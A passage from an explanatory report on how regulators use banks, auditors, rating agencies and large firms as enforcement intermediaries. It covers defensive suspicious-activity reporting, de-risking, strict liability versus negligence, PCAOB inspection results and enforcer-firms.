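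Even the final penalty may not have exceeded by much what TD saved by underspending on compliance. Spread over a decade, $3.1 billion is about $310 million a year. Gao and colleagues cite a press report that the largest banks spend more than $1 billion a year on compliance. TD would have needed to spend less than that, but a bank that expected a similar fine ten years later could still have decided that underspending was worth it.

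### The "crying wolf" model

Harsher fines for failing to report money laundering can make banks' reports less useful. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) attributes this to the government fining banks for laundering they fail to report but never for reporting honest customers. A bank that fears a large fine will report transactions it barely suspects, a practice called defensive reporting. One false report named Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

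The model covers a single money transfer. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it a high or low signal about whether the transfer is laundering. The bank then decides whether to file a report. A short form cannot convey everything the bank knows, so the government sees only whether a report has arrived. The government then chooses how hard to investigate, and fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report.

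Let α be the share of transfers that are laundering and δ the chance that the signal is right. The probability of laundering after a high signal is

αδ / [αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)]

and after a low signal it is

α(1 − δ) / [α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ]

Suppose 1 per cent of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 transfers, the bank would see the following.

| | Laundering | Honest | Total | Chance of laundering |
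|---|---|---|---|---|
| High signal | 90 | 990 | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| Low signal | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 | 0.11% |
| All transfers | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

If the bank reports only high signals, most reports still concern honest customers, because laundering is rare. But a reported transfer is 74 times as likely to be laundering as an unreported one, so investigators know where to look. If the bank reports everything, a reported transfer has only a 1 per cent chance of being laundering, which the government knew already.

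Takáts assumes that each extra unit of investigation costs more than the last, so the government investigates each transfer in proportion to the chance that it is laundering. With the numbers above, selective reporting leads to about 7.5 times as many prosecutions as reporting everything. Part of that increase comes from extra spending, since better leads justify more investigation. On a fixed budget, selective reporting would still lead to about 2.7 times as many.

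### How large the fine should be

A bank will report even a low-signal transfer if

(chance that it is laundering) × (chance that the government uncovers it) × fine > cost of filing a report

Suppose a report costs $100 to file, and the government uncovers 0.5 per cent of the laundering that banks do not report. A low-signal transfer has a 0.11 per cent chance of being laundering, so a fine above about $17.8 million makes it cheaper for the bank to report every transfer. If monitoring costs $1 a transfer, the bank will not monitor at all when the fine is below about $262,000. Between these two amounts, it monitors every transfer and reports only the high-signal ones.

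In the model, fines above the upper limit are worse for society than no fines at all. The government learns nothing from the reports in either case, but with high fines the banks also pay for monitoring and paperwork.

Takáts therefore recommends lower fines where they have become excessive. He also concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates harder, which already raises the bank's risk. If the government in the example doubles its effort and uncovers 1 per cent of unreported laundering, the upper limit drops to $8.9 million. A $12 million fine that used to produce selective reporting would now cause the bank to report everything.

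His other main remedy is a fee for each report. Each extra report makes the others less informative, and a fee would make the bank take that into account. The fee matters most when reports are cheap. With a 1 per cent prior and a 90 per cent accurate signal, a fine can get the bank both to monitor and to report selectively only if monitoring a transfer costs less than about eight times as much as filing a report. If software cut the cost of a report to 10 cents while monitoring still cost $1, no fine could achieve both, but adding a fee of 3 cents a report would make it possible again.

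The government could return the fees to the banking industry, so the industry as a whole need not lose money. Setting the fee is harder, because too high a fee would also suppress useful reports, and the government cannot observe how suspicious the bank really was. Takáts also suggests a safe harbour, in which supervisors promise a bank with a good reporting record that they will not fine it for a certain period. That would reduce the pressure to report everything, but TD's ten years of neglect are a reason to keep the period short.

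### More reports, fewer prosecutions

American data from the late 1990s and early 2000s fit the model's prediction. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of suspicious activity reports filed by banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money laundering prosecutions fell after peaking in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks seemed to believe they could stay out of trouble by filing more reports, whether or not the activity was suspicious.

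These trends are weak evidence of cause and effect. Investigators' priorities changed after the attacks of September 2001, and the figures include only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence. A drug trafficking conviction that a bank report helped secure would not appear in them.

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) offers a better test. It covers 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, of which supervisors inspected 325, and compares how reporting changed at each inspected bank after the visit with how it changed at uninspected banks over the same period. Its preferred estimates give more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region, type and past reporting.

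If inspections only frightened banks into reporting defensively, the extra reports should have been mostly worthless. The researchers could test this because Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates the risk of each one from 0 to 5.

| Outcome, per bank and quarter | Change after inspection |
|---|---|
| All reports | 3.6 more (18%) |
| Reports that the authority rated low-risk | 1.6 more |
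| Reports that the authority rated high-risk | 1.7 more |
| High-risk share of reports | No clear change |
| Chance of filing at least one report | 8 percentage points higher |

Useful reports therefore increased about as much as weak ones. Inspections had an effect mainly when they led to formal action, which ranged from a letter of reprimand to a fine. An inspection followed by no action added about one report a quarter, too few to distinguish from chance, whereas formal action added about four more.

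The supervisors did not choose banks at random, and the researchers worked for the Bank of Italy and its intelligence unit, the same bodies that inspected the banks and rated the reports. The ratings measure apparent risk, not whether a report led to a conviction. Even so, the study is good evidence that pressure on banks does not automatically produce useless reports.

The Italian evidence is consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts that stronger incentives help until they become excessive. The typical Italian bank filed only two reports a quarter, so many banks may have been reporting too little. If so, modest sanctions would have moved them towards the best level of reporting, while the threat of a penalty as large as TD's might have pushed them past it.

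### Lowering the bar for a report

dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about Italy. They studied its provinces from 2009 to 2012, just after the country had replaced fixed reporting criteria with a system that relied more on banks' own judgment of risk. The change was supposed to reduce needless reports.

In this model, each bank sets a bar for how much evidence it needs before it reports a customer. A lower bar catches more launderers but also more honest customers. One bar between the extremes deters laundering best, because it creates the largest gap between a guilty customer's chance of being reported and an innocent one's. The bar that produces the fewest errors is usually different, so banks may have to choose between accuracy and deterrence.

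The researchers infer that Italian banks lowered the bar for reporting, which probably increased false alarms and reduced missed cases. But they could not observe the bar, so they estimated it from the number of reports relative to other recorded crimes. Because the estimate depends on the number of reports, it is not surprising that a lower estimated bar went with more reports. Nobody knows the true amount of laundering, so they used police reports of it instead.

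The two Italian studies are compatible. The new system may have led banks in general to file more needless reports, while inspections led particular banks to file more reports of both kinds. The style of supervision may also matter. Gara and colleagues cite a comparison of the Netherlands and the United States after similar changes, which found that reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors focused on educating banks. In the United States, which relied on harsh sanctions, banks filed more reports, but the reports did not become more informative.

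### When lax banks file more reports

A bank can also file many reports because it has too many criminal customers. Gao and colleagues modelled banks that choose how strictly to report suspicious transactions. A lax bank reports a smaller share of them, but it also attracts launderers and so handles more of them. If the second effect is larger, the lax bank files more reports than a strict one.

The researchers compared changes in reporting between counties in the same American state. Where the bank market was one standard deviation more concentrated, banks filed 11 to 16 per cent fewer suspicious activity reports per resident. Banks with higher profits and more capital also filed fewer. To test whether profits themselves made the difference, the researchers looked at banks that received unexpected deposits from shale gas booms in other states. Those banks filed fewer reports in counties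 unaffected by the drilling, which fits the idea that a profitable bank has less need of risky customers.

Defensive reporting could produce some of the same patterns, for instance if struggling banks were more afraid of fines. But needless reports should not predict later misconduct, and the researchers found that banks with more reports were more likely to be caught breaking the rules afterwards. This evidence is also limited, because regulators may look harder at banks that file many reports, and a bank can both attract criminals and report defensively. Still, a supervisor who counts reports could easily mistake a bank that launderers prefer for a vigilant one.

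### How much the reports are used

American businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, according to *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a summary of FinCEN's annual review by the law firm OlarteMoure. The year before, they filed 4.7 million, along with 20.5 million currency reports (ABA Banking Journal, *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings*, 2025). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower count of 4.1 million for calendar 2025, with banks and credit unions filing just over half.

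FinCEN once estimated that a report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours. At that rate, 4.8 million reports a year take between 2.4 million and 14.4 million hours, not counting the time staff spend on alerts they dismiss.

Investigators do use many of the reports. In fiscal 2023, about 15 per cent of active FBI investigations had a direct link to a suspicious activity or currency report, according to FinCEN figures cited in RegReport (2024). The share was 37 per cent for organised drug crime. At the criminal investigation arm of the IRS, the US tax agency, 80 per cent of investigations involved suspicious activity reports, according to Newsworthyish's *The Business of Getting Paid*. The IRS also credits teams that review the reports with seizing $385.4 million in assets over three years.

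Far fewer investigations begin with a report. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting system, puts the share at 11.7 per cent of IRS investigations and says the reports' value has fallen for four years in a row. Neither side's figures show what share of all reports anyone uses, which would best measure how diluted the reports are.

The strength of the crying-wolf argument depends on how investigators use the reports. Takáts assumes that the government uses them to decide whom to investigate, and for that purpose dilution is a serious problem. It matters less when an agent already has a suspect and searches a database for the name. Irrelevant reports on other people then do little harm, and a report that seemed pointless when the bank filed it may turn out to help. The stronger objections to keeping reports for such searches are the cost to banks and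 the amount of private information the government collects about innocent people.

### Dropping whole groups of customers

A bank can also protect itself by refusing to serve anyone who might cause trouble. When banks restrict or end services to whole categories of customers instead of managing the risk each customer poses, regulators call it de-risking.

Suppose a money-transfer shop brings a bank $10,000 a year in fees and costs $7,000 a year to monitor. If the bank also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of missing a laundering case and paying a $5 million penalty, the expected penalty is another $5,000. The bank loses $2,000 a year on average, so it closes the account, even though the shop is almost certainly honest. Nobody fines the bank for wrongly dropping an honest customer, just as nobody fines it for filing needless reports.

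The US Government Accountability Office (2018) surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated that 80 per cent had closed accounts over money laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. About the same share limited or refused accounts for customers in categories they considered high-risk. Some of those closures were surely justified, but the survey could not separate them from the rest.

International payments show a similar retreat. A bank in a small country often depends on a correspondent, a foreign bank that makes payments abroad on its behalf. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) reports that the number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments grew. Countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit finance lost more of them. Cost-cutting and bank mergers also contributed,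 so money-laundering rules do not explain the whole decline.

Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) came closer to isolating the effect of regulation. They found that when the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets anti-laundering standards, publicly listed a country as high-risk, the number of payments the country received from abroad fell by up to 10 per cent. Gao and colleagues also cite two 2020 studies showing that tighter anti-laundering rules can reduce the money banks have available and so affect local lending.

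De-risking can defeat its own purpose when the customers a bank drops move to informal money-transfer networks, such as hawala. These networks usually leave no proper paper trail, so the government can no longer see the payments. The honest shopkeeper also loses an account without a finding of wrongdoing, as merchants did when card networks cut them off.

These closures are harder to challenge because banks are not allowed to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), American regulators clarified in September 2026 that banks may still tell a customer that a closure relates to suspected fraud and ask what a transaction was for. A customer who hears the reason can try to answer it, but the clarification did not create a right of appeal.

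### FinCEN's 2026 proposal

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed the broadest change to these duties in decades. FinCEN says in its fact sheet that banks could move staff and money from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. If a bank had properly set up its compliance programme, bank regulators could bring certain supervisory or enforcement actions only for the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first.

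Three of the federal banking agencies joined the April proposal. In July the Federal Reserve published its own version, which would direct enforcement at "significant or systemic" failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, as Morrison Foerster reports. In late October, when the overhaul was still a proposal, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

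The crying-wolf model supports part of the plan. A bank that no longer fears punishment for one missed transaction has less reason to report everything. But the Italian study found that inspections worked mainly when a formal response followed, and a letter of reprimand could be enough. If the new rule discourages supervisors from acting on moderate problems, it may remove the mild, early pressure that worked in Italy and leave only rare, enormous penalties.

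TD left 92 per cent of its transaction volume unmonitored, which is a systemic failure by any reasonable definition. But in the early years, when regulators were raising concerns, its programme looked adequate on paper, and the bank could have argued that it had established the programme properly and was only running it imperfectly. The final rule would need to let supervisors act at that stage.

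FinCEN has continued to punish deliberate violations in the meantime. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker for breaking the Bank Secrecy Act. Its earlier $14.5 million fine against the same firm evidently did not solve the problem.

Other changes affect what banks can learn about their customers. In August FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government, which removed a register that banks might have used to check what customers told them. On 17 November it proposed new rules on customer checks. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026), these would specify what banks must ask about a company's owners and make permanent an exemption that spares banks from asking again each time an existing customer opens another account. The FDIC (2026),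 a federal bank regulator, welcomed the greater flexibility. Asking less often saves money, but it also makes banks slower to learn that a company has changed hands.

### Strict liability or negligence

The law can punish an intermediary in two main ways. Under strict liability, it pays whenever it misses misconduct, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. In the example of 10,000 transfers, even a bank that monitors every transfer misses ten cases of laundering. It pays for each one the government uncovers under strict liability, but pays nothing under negligence.

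Under strict liability, courts do not have to decide how much care was enough, and banks have a reason to invest in better detection. But the careful bank will pass the cost on to its customers. If the misses cost it $50,000 each on average, that adds about $56 to each of the 8,920 transfers it did not report. Launderers would hardly notice, since estimates that Takáts cites put the price of professional laundering at 5 to 15 per cent of the money. For an honest family sending $200 abroad, however, the charge would be about 28 per cent of the transfer. As such customers leave, the remaining ones become riskier on average, and the bank may close the whole line of business.

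A negligence rule avoids punishing a careful bank for bad luck, but someone has to judge afterwards whether the bank was careful. A court cannot reconstruct what a bank clerk knew at the time, a problem that also arises when an auditor pleads ignorance of a client's corruption. Hindsight also makes missed signals look obvious. Takáts notes that the American rules formally punish poor procedures, but argues that the real test is whether the bank reported transactions that later turned out to be suspicious. If so, the bank faces something close to strict liability, which it can avoid by filing a report, and this encourages defensive reporting.

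Tuch examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to extend the reporting model to lawyers, accountants and investment banks. These gatekeepers would have to tell regulators of any suspicion about a client and would receive immunity in return. Because the duty would begin at suspicion, they would raise concerns before becoming too attached to a deal, and would find it harder to avoid liability by not looking for problems.

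It is hard to decide how far the immunity should reach. Consider an investment bank that reports its doubts about a company whose shares it is about to sell. If the immunity is narrow, the bank must still investigate the company to avoid liability for fraud, and its report may prove that it saw warning signs and should have investigated harder. If the immunity is broad, the bank can file a report and stop checking. Tuch still favours the proposal, and would add incentives for gatekeepers on the same deal to share information, since a lawyer and an accountant may each see only part of a suspicious pattern. But he doubts it is easy to show that gatekeeper liability deters wrongdoing at lower cost than punishing the company and the people responsible.

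The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased credit rating agencies' liability by making it easier for investors to sue them and for regulators to punish them. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (2015), Dimitrov, Palia and Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law. After it passed, the agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings of default, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The researchers found no sign that ratings had become more accurate.

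The financial crisis had also damaged the agencies' reputations, which could have made them more cautious without any new law. The researchers interpret the results as agencies protecting their reputations, and the effects were stronger in industries where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced little competition from Fitch and had more reputation to protect. Whether the pressure came from the law or from concern for their reputations, agencies that had been too generous before the crisis became more pessimistic but no better informed.

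Supervisors can reduce this problem by penalising failures that they can verify without hindsight. They can check from a bank's records whether its software covers its transactions, and the gap at TD was visible before anyone traced a drug payment. Supervisors could also take a random sample of a bank's alerts, both reported and dismissed, and have a second team judge them without knowing what the bank decided, as the back-checkers in Gujarat repeated auditors' pollution readings. They would then mark the bank down for needless reports as well as missed ones. Like a reporting fee, this would discourage the bank from reporting everything, but without charging it for reports worth filing.

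## Licensing and inspecting the intermediary

A state can fine an intermediary only after something has gone wrong. It can act earlier by requiring targets to use the intermediary's service, deciding who may provide it, inspecting the work, and barring those who do it badly. The United States does all of this with company auditors. A company that sells shares to the public must hire an auditor to check its annual accounts, and only firms registered with a national audit regulator may do the work. The regulator inspects those firms and can bar them or their staff from auditing public companies.

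### What each kind of backing changes

| State backing | What it mainly strengthens | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Making the service compulsory | Leverage, because the target cannot do without it | Incentive, because even a poor intermediary has customers |
| Licensing providers | Supervision, because the state sets entry standards and has something to take away | Capacity and competition, because fewer firms can do the work |
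| Inspecting the work | Supervision and incentive, because poor work is more likely to come to light | Visibility, if intermediaries look only at what inspectors check |
| Removing bad performers | Incentive, because a dishonest intermediary can lose all its business | Later supervision, if too few firms remain to replace the next offender |

A company that voluntarily buys an audit wants to convince investors, so it wants an auditor they trust. Once audits are compulsory, companies with something to hide must buy them too, and they prefer a lenient auditor. The mandate gives every auditor more leverage but also guarantees work to auditors that investors would not have chosen.

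Licensing can keep the most lenient and least competent suppliers out of the market, which makes bypass harder. But it can create shortages, as happened when the EU raised its standards for medical device certifiers.

The threat of removal is powerful if the intermediary believes it. Suppose an auditor would lose $500,000 in future fees by reporting a client honestly, its licence is worth $40 million, and losing the licence is the only penalty for a false report. If the regulator revokes the licence every time it discovers a false report, honest reporting is more profitable when the chance of discovery is above 1.25 per cent. If it revokes the licence only one time in ten, because companies would have no other auditor to use, the chance of discovery must be above 12.5 per cent. Regulators face this problem with the very large audit firms, whose number fell from five to four when Arthur Andersen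 collapsed.

### Auditors who reviewed one another

Before 2002 the American audit profession largely regulated itself. Its professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, coordinated a programme in which audit firms reviewed one another's work. Other auditors have the expertise to judge an audit but little reason to be strict. A firm that writes a harsh review may get one in return, and bad publicity about audits hurts the whole profession. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, point out that public regulators also have weaknesses, including limited resources, political pressure and capture, so replacing peer review would not necessarily improve oversight.

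The Enron scandal discredited the old system. Demetrios Logothetis, who now chairs the US audit regulator, blames Andersen's internal controls (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). He says Andersen's technical experts told the partner in charge of the Enron audit exactly what the accounting should be, but the firm let each partner make the final decision, and that partner ignored the experts.

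Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation that sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, appoints the board's five members and approves its budget. Most of the PCAOB's funding comes from a fee on public companies, so it does not depend on audit firms for income the way an auditor depends on its clients.

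### How an inspection works

The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and those that audit fewer at least once every three years. In 2025, inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four: Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). Inspectors choose most audits by risk and some at random, then concentrate on the parts that matter most to the company's accounts. At Deloitte, they examined revenue in 51 of the 64 audits.

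The most serious finding is a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still be correct. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board. After the board issues the final version, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC to review any finding. The published report describes the deficiencies without naming the clients. Criticism of the firm's wider quality controls is published only if the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months.

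An inspection reveals more about a firm than about any single audit. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, 20 of them are seriously deficient, and inspectors pick 64 at random. They have a 74 per cent chance of picking at least one deficient audit, but the partner responsible for any one of the 20 has only a 6.4 per cent chance of having that audit inspected. Inspections therefore work largely by giving the firm a reason to discipline its own partners.

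Inspectors are more likely to find problems when they choose audits by risk, but firms can often guess which clients the inspectors will pick. Logothetis, who spent 40 years at EY, said that firms send "an army of people" to review those clients' files. The extra review may catch real errors, but it also makes the inspected audits look better than the rest. Firms cannot prepare like this for audits that inspectors choose at random.

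### Evidence that inspection improves audits

The PCAOB inspects every American firm that audits public companies, so researchers have drawn their comparison group from foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect those companies' auditors too, but some governments have barred it from doing so.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often issued going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed less evidence of earnings management, which means adjusting accounts to reach a desired profit. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began, so the inspected auditors are unlikely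 to have been better all along.

Auditors who fear inspectors could issue more warnings without doing better audits, much as credit rating agencies became more pessimistic but no more accurate after the Dodd-Frank Act. The lower level of earnings management counts against that explanation, because it suggests that the accounts themselves had improved. The difference also appeared in countries that already had an audit regulator, so American inspectors seem to have had an effect beyond that of local supervision.

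Several other researchers, including Nemit Shroff, have used differences in PCAOB access to foreign auditors. Gipper and colleagues describe the wider research on inspections as somewhat mixed but conclude that investors and clients generally respond to inspection reports.

Their study tested whether inspections made investors trust company accounts more. If investors trust a company's figures, its share price should move further when profits are higher or lower than they expected. The PCAOB carried out limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003 and began full inspections of large American auditors in 2004, while the foreign auditors in the comparison group were still outside its programme. It then phased in inspections of small American auditors over three years. In both comparisons, share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once a company's auditor came under inspection.

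The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also introduced new rules on companies' internal controls, but these do not explain the result, because the effect was even stronger among companies exempt from some of the most demanding rules. Two of the three researchers held advisory or research positions at the PCAOB. Their study measures how much investors trusted the accounts, not whether the accounts were reliable, and it does not compare the benefits of inspection with its costs.

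### The fall in deficiencies in 2025

In August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest audit firms. Ho and Flook report the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four combined** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
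| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, argues that auditors are unlikely to have improved so quickly. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate in 2025 would have been between 14 and 17 per cent. Kramer estimates the odds that chance alone produced the fall from 20 to 8 per cent at about 1 in 14,000. His calculation assumes that the audits inspected in the two years were equally difficult, but inspectors choose most of them by risk, so a change in how they choose could also change the rate.

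Audits may really have improved. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reports that George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, said in September 2025 that early results showed fewer serious flaws than in 2024. The current chair took office months later. Deficiency rates have also been very low before, with inspectors finding deficiencies in only 4 per cent of the Deloitte audits they reviewed in 2020. However, the PCAOB published a staff study of the reasons for the Big Four's improvement in 2024 but did not publish one for the much larger improvement in 2025.

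The other main possibility is that the regulator became more lenient. Erica Williams lost her post as chair in July 2025, and the SEC later replaced all but one of the board's members. Logothetis became chair in February 2026. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the board can change any finding by its staff, and wrote in July 2026 that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings.

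Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, because the reports were finished on different dates. Those on Deloitte and KPMG were ready on 21 May, PwC's on 12 June and EY's on 22 July, whereas all four reports had carried the same date the previous year. He thinks it less likely that the SEC overturned the findings, because the PCAOB would normally have published a redacted report during the SEC's review, and none appeared. In a separate case, however, the PCAOB (2026) did update an earlier inspection report after an SEC decision.

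Kramer also asks whether former EY staff stayed out of decisions about the firm. Logothetis and his chief of staff both used to work at EY, as did the SEC's chief accountant, and EY's deficiencies fell the most among the Big Four.

The dates are weak evidence, because Deloitte's report was among the first to be ready even though Deloitte had the same 5 per cent rate as EY. The two smaller firms also improved a good deal, which is easier to explain by better auditing or milder inspection at all the firms than by special treatment for the Big Four. Some of the improvement is probably real, given the earlier trend and Botic's early figures, but the published results cannot show how much.

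Kramer suggests that companies' audit committees, the board members who oversee the auditor, ask the audit firms what changed between the draft and final reports. Congress could ask the PCAOB the same question. That would reveal any findings the PCAOB had removed, but not whether inspectors had become less strict in the first place. Back-checks like Gujarat's, on a random sample of inspected audits, could test that.

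### The PCAOB under new leadership

The PCAOB has kept its legal powers to inspect and discipline auditors, after the Senate in 2025 dropped a proposal to abolish it. But the SEC approved a 2026 budget for it of $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4 per cent (Ho 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's disciplinary actions fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and that its penalties halved to about $17.6 million.

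In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that the PCAOB was considering deep cuts to its inspection staff, according to Going Concern's *Friday Footnotes* (2026). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But in November it created five specialist enforcement units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

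In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member asked why falling deficiency rates should not justify budget and staff cuts if higher rates had justified increases. That argument is reasonable if the rates measure only audit quality. If they also depend on how strict the inspectors are, lenient inspections will lower the rates and may lead the PCAOB to employ fewer inspectors.

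Logothetis also wants inspectors to pay more attention to firms' quality-control systems. He compares the PCAOB to the Federal Aviation Administration, which checks an airline's maintenance records and procedures instead of inspecting a few dozen aircraft. Andersen's failure supports his case, because an inspector who read only individual audit files might never have learned that its partners could overrule the experts. But system checks rely heavily on a firm's own records, and the breast implant maker PIP used its records to deceive its certifier.

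The public, including investors, might also see fewer findings if inspectors spent more time on firms' quality controls and less on individual audits, even if the inspectors came to understand the firms better. The law requires the PCAOB to publish the deficiencies it finds in individual audits, but a firm can keep criticism of its quality controls secret by fixing the problem within a year. Logothetis says he does not want to review fewer audits, and maintaining that number would help keep findings public.

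### Credit ratings with the force of law

State backing can also protect an intermediary that does poor work. American regulators began writing credit ratings into their rules in the 1930s, and did so much more widely from the 1970s, for example to decide which bonds an institution could buy or how much capital it had to hold. By 2004, at least eight federal statutes, some fifty federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws and regulations referred to ratings, according to *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck, 2017).

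The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argues that the agencies were then selling "regulatory licenses" as well as information. Suppose a rule lets a bank hold $2 of capital against $100 of highly rated bonds, but $8 against $100 of other bonds. The bank will pay more for a highly rated bond even if it thinks the rating is worthless, so the issuer has a reason to buy the rating. The agency can therefore lose much of its reputation for accuracy without losing its customers. Official recognition also made it harder for new agencies to compete. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch hold about 95 per cent of the world market.

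After the rating agencies badly underestimated the risk of mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis, Congress tried to end regulators' reliance on ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed references to ratings from federal statutes and gave federal agencies a year to replace those in their own regulations. At the start of that year, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, contained about 2,000 such references. The SEC removed several sets of them in 2011 and 2013, but by the end of 2016 federal regulators had carried out fewer than half of the Act's requirements on ratings.

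Regulators had trouble finding a substitute for credit ratings. Treating all bonds alike would encourage banks to buy the riskiest ones, which pay the most interest. Rules tied to market prices would loosen in a boom and tighten in a slump. Regulators often turned to banks' own internal ratings, but these let the banks, the targets of the rules, judge themselves, and small banks had difficulty producing them. Hardly anyone supported a government rating agency, because it would be expensive and open to political pressure.

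The agencies kept most of their power. Moody's revenue grew from $1.8 billion in 2008 to $3.5 billion in 2015, and investors continued to expect ratings from the largest agencies because other investors did. This doesn't isolate the effect of removing official backing, because many of the references stayed in place and a busier bond market would also have raised Moody's income. But Kruck plausibly argues that official recognition helped make ratings a market habit that did not depend on the rules that had encouraged it.

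Kruck expects an intermediary to be harder to displace if it was already powerful when the regulator enlisted it, if the regulator gave it a lot of authority, and if the regulator has relied on it for a long time. This is a dilemma for regulators, who usually choose intermediaries for the strengths that later make them hard to control. A regulator can reduce the risk by recognizing intermediaries for a fixed term and keeping enough expert staff to do some of the work itself. Closer supervision alone may not help. Kruck warns that the Dodd-Frank Act's registration and oversight rules may have made credit rating agencies look more trustworthy to investors and discouraged new competitors.

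### Large companies that police their suppliers

Regulators increasingly require companies that are already powerful to police the businesses they deal with. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, calls these companies enforcer-firms. American regulators have required Facebook to monitor the privacy practices of app developers, BP to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms, and American Express to watch for deception by debt collectors and call centres. An enforcer-firm's contracts give it the right to inspect its business partners. If a partner breaks the rules, the firm must put pressure on it or stop dealing with it.

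This reverses the relationship that weakens ordinary auditors. When regulators ordered Facebook to hire an auditor to certify its privacy practices, the company could have responded to a bad report by hiring a different one. An app developer has no such power over Facebook, and may lose most of its users if Facebook cuts it off. The enforcer-firm also learns a lot about its partners through ordinary business and may have far more staff than the regulator. Goldman Sachs had about 950 compliance employees in 2016, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, had 416 people to examine Goldman and many other large banks when Van Loo wrote.

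An enforcer-firm may still have little leverage over a supplier with many other customers. If a call centre earns the same amount from each of twenty banks, losing one costs it only 5 per cent of its revenue. Each bank may also assume that another is watching the call centre. A firm can find it hard to see what its supplier is doing if the supplier provides complicated software, or if it withholds information from a client that might become a competitor. Van Loo notes that Amazon has a reputation for studying its suppliers' businesses and then taking the work in-house.

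Paying the supplier also does not guarantee that the enforcer-firm wants to find violations. A call centre that misleads customers may sell more of the bank's products, and the bank then profits until the regulator finds out. In one court case, a healthcare company sent a telemarketer written reprimands while its representative assured the telemarketer that the reprimands were only for the record.

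Van Loo acknowledges that large companies are untested in this role. Public inspection has a better record, though its effects can be small. He cites a study in which more frequent inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency reduced factories' air pollution by about 3 per cent. But he argues that the realistic alternative to an enforcer-firm is often no direct oversight, because Congress is unlikely to pay for enough inspectors to visit thousands of small suppliers.

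### Making enforcer-firms accountable

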